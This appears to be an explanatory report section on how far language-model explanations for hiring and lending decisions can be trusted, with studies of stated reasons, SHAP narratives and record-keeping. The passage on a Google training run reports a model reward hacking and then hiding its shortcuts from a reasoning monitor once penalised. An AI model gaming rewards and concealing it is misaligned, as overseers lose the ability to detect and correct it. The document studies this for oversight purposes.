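If a model gives a lack of cloud experience as its reason for rejecting an applicant, a tester can add that experience to the application and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small models and quiz questions, using possible answers, such as films, as the "candidates". When a model gave the lack of a date of death for the director as its reason for ruling out a film, Rastogi added a date to the film's profile. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

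In one set of 387 questions, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Two further sets, one with different models and one with more options per question, didn't clearly confirm this. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect on the option the model had criticised than on one it hadn't mentioned. A tester who adds cloud experience to a CV therefore also needs a control, because otherwise the effect of any edit might be mistaken for proof that the stated reason was real.

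About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model described as missing. The rate for CVs may differ, but someone can easily catch this kind of error before a rejection goes out by looking for the "missing" experience in the CV. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, similarly compares models' assessments with the CVs, and notes that a match doesn't establish that the explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

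### Turning attributions into prose

A lender can keep its existing model for the decision and use a language model only to write the letter explaining it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this approach on 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. Five language models received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation for that person.

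The smaller language models stated the correct direction of a feature's effect only 71–76% of the time. If a letter covers three features and each stated direction independently has a 75% chance of being correct, all three will be correct in 42% of letters.

The mistakes tend to be plausible. Suppose a lender's model has learned, oddly, that a high income slightly raises the risk of default for very small loans. A language model given this attribution may write that the applicant's high income helped her, because one would expect it to. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a real example. The narrative said that a borrower's age, income and purpose for borrowing had raised the estimated risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. It also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk. The researchers thought the text would pass casual review,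 but three of the four statements they could check were backwards.

That is a single case, and other measurements look better. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, the narratives mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. But this measures only coverage, and a narrative can mention every important feature and still be wrong about which ones raised the prediction and which lowered it.

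Some groups may also get worse explanations than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that false statements were more common for certain feature values, and some groups had those values more often than others. When the language model was also given a person's sex, race or age, it sometimes explained less or used more negative wording for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the personal characteristics removed most of the other differences, so a lender would need to do both.

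Errors in narratives are easy to find automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text. The system compares these with the SHAP table, and another model corrects any mismatches. The lender in our example doesn't need such a system, because ordinary software can insert three figures into a fixed letter without reversing their meaning. A language model is more useful for answering an applicant's questions afterwards, because a fixed text can't cover them all.

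Customer ratings are a poor substitute for such checks. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

### What readable reasoning costs

A developer might be tempted to penalise a model's reasoning during training when it reveals cheating. Google did this by accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the result. The penalty was for *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task, and in this run it also applied to the written reasoning.

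Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored the model by counting those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

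Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping the reasoning informative means giving up a seemingly direct way to discourage bad behaviour. An employer that adapts a model for hiring faces the same trade-off, because training the model never to mention gender may stop the mentions without removing the preference.

Training a model to write readable reasoning can also make it less accurate. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. People also found its solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

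More recent evidence is less direct. In a small pilot by Rastogi, asking models which option they had ruled out left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.2% compared with 68.4%. The pilot measured the effect on accuracy of asking for a reason, which takes much less effort than training a model to give good ones.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be more faithful. In Young's tests, one model typically wrote 951 tokens of reasoning and acknowledged 85% of the hints that changed its answers. Another typically wrote 3,818 tokens and acknowledged 57%.

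Developers may also move some reasoning out of the text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If more models do this, employers and lenders will have less written reasoning to store, and what they store may describe less of the decision.

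### Why imperfect reasoning is still useful

An explanation can leave things out and still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including predictions about people's income and whether employees would leave. For each pair, five other language models saw the first model's answer to one case and tried to predict its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation.

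The researchers report the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

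However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The predictors were also language models, so the study doesn't show that a recruiter would benefit as much.

These results are consistent with the hiring studies. If gender changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions it can still help predict most of the other 96. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. But the researchers weren't looking for small, consistent preferences, which take hundreds or thousands of paired cases to detect.

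A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of which factors mattered than of which didn't. An employer should investigate if it cites an applicant's age, but age may still have mattered if it doesn't. Even at the end of Google's accidental experiment, the model's reasoning mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading it would have uncovered many of them.

### What a deployer can truthfully record

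An employer that uses a language model to screen CVs can't document exactly why the model rejected someone, but it can document a lot about how the decision came about:

| Record | Contents for a rejected CV |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The CV and job advert exactly as the model received them |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any company description or comments from staff |
| Model | Its name, version and settings, and the date |
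| Output | The recommendation and any available reasoning, unedited |
| Tests | Results of paired tests with the same prompt and model version |
| Human review | Who read the CV, what they checked, what they decided and why |

The model's instructions deserve as much care as its version. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of the company to the prompt brought back a bias that had almost disappeared, so an employer wouldn't learn much about its real system from a test with a shorter prompt.

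These records can also make a decision repeatable. With the randomness turned off, Rastogi's models gave the same answer in all 1,264 repeat runs. An employer that uses a model over the internet may lose access to the version behind a decision, so it should at least keep the original output.

The file should include the model's own explanation with a label such as "Explanation generated by the model. We have not verified that these reasons determined its recommendation." Without the label, an auditor or a court reading the file later could mistake the explanation for a finding about what caused the decision.

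But a label doesn't give the applicant a reason. Article 86 of the AI Act will require an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The records cover the system's role well. For the main elements, the employer needs reasons it can defend, and a recruiter can supply them only by assessing the CV. If the recruiter instead copies the model's paragraph into the review field, the applicant gets the same explanation without the label.

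An American lender that lets a language model make credit decisions would struggle to show that its denial letters give the real principal reasons, as Regulation B requires.

A safer approach would be to have the language model find facts and let a fixed rule make the decision. For example, an employer could have the model extract each applicant's years of relevant experience, and reject anyone with fewer than three. The model might still misread a CV, but the employer could tell a rejected applicant, "We counted two years of relevant experience, and this job requires three," and she could check that against her CV.
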